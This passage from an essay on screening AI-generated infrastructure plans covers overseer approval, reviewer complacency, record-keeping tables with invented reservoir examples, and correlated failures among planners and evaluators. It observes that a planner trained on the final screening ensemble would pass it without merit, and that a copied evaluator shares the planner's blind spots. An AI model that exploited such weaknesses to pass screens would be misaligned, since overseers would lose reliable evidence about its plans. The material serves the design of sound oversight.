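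Neither method supplies the missing record of outcomes. An overseer's approval is only as good as the overseer's foresight, and under deep uncertainty people disagree about what to expect. Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy foresight can work well, but they tested it on tasks with a right answer. They also warn that MONA may stop a system from learning excellent strategies that people can't understand, and they don't recommend it for today's systems. In screening, the final ensemble should be kept out of training altogether, because when a planner passes an ensemble it trained on, the result shows mainly that the training worked.

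### Whether to screen plans anyway

Supporters can reasonably say that a screen without a track record is still better than trusting one forecast, but the fair comparison is with a careful forecaster who tests several assumptions. The rerun of the Turkish power plant appraisal exposed a false claim without any outcome data. That is a strong case for using screens to look for faults, but it doesn't justify treating a high score as approval.

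Critics worry that a pass will give false assurance. Suppose human reviewers catch 60% of serious flaws. Adding a screen that independently catches 30% would reduce the share that gets past both from 40% to 28%. But if reviewers relax when they see a pass and catch only 40% of flaws, the share rises to 42%, slightly worse than with no screen. Whether reviewers would relax that much is an open question, but researchers could test it by showing the pass to some reviewers and withholding it from others. Until someone does, reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the screen's result.

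Better forecasts could make screening less necessary. If the three reservoir futures are equally likely, a perfect forecast would save even the adaptive utility about 47 million on average. AI forecasters have improved quickly, but their record covers questions that resolve within months, so they may reduce the need to screen a two-year plan long before they reduce it for a dam. Forecasts also can't settle disputes about values. For now, the two methods work well together. A screen can show that a plan fails when imports drop by 30%, and a forecaster can then estimate how likely such a drop is.

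On present evidence, a board should act on a well-explained rejection but treat a pass only as permission to keep examining the plan. Many people will want more from an expensive analysis, and the board will still have to make the final decision.

### A record for each plan

Organizations that screen AI plans could start building the missing record now. Any planner should keep a file of the options, assumptions and dissent, and that file needs some additions when an AI system writes the plan. The entries below are invented examples for the reservoir.

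| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Drafts | 41 drafts screened and 3 passed; all 41 kept |
| AI systems | Name, version and training cut-off of the planner and of each evaluator |
| What the planner saw | Scores for earlier drafts, but not the futures in the final test |
| Test, fixed before the first draft | Cost of no more than 400 million in at least 90% of 10,000 futures |
| Failure conditions | Imports down by over 30% and construction longer than eight years |
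| Prediction | Misses its goals in at most 5% of cases outside those conditions |
| Best rival | Building now, which should cost 40 million less in the best-estimate future |
| Decision | Accepted by six votes to one, with the reasons on both sides |
| Later checks | Demand, imports and spending every five years, against the prediction |

Organizations should keep the same record for rejected plans. Otherwise they will learn how often accepted plans fail but never how often the screen rejected a good one. For small, reversible tasks, such as next month's maintenance schedule, they could carry out a few rejected plans chosen at random, though this would not be acceptable for a project like a dam.

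Small tasks also produce results soonest. In *roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, Turan, Collins and colleagues plan to begin with modest, specialized tools that institutions can use in the near term, and to use feedback on them to improve the larger design. If those institutions recorded their predictions as well as whether they liked the tool, the feedback could include evidence about outcomes.

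Many such records can still contain little evidence. Suppose 200 utilities use the same AI model, and its plans tend to depend on electricity for pumping staying cheap. All 200 plans will look good if it does and fail together if the price doubles. With a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the 200 plans provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster who assumed one winner had a good chance of topping the rankings without being the most skilled.

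The same applies to the evaluators. If the planner overlooks a hazard 10% of the time and an independent evaluator also overlooks it 10% of the time, both miss it in 1% of plans. If the evaluator is another copy of the planner, the figure could be close to 10%. Drexler asks for independent critics but notes that his design describes roles, which one capable model could fill. Buying the evaluator from another company may help less than it seems to, because modern models are all closely related through training on the web, directly or through each other's output, as Levine and colleagues point out. An auditor can measure how much it helps by comparing which hazards each model missed, so the record should include the name and version of every system involved.
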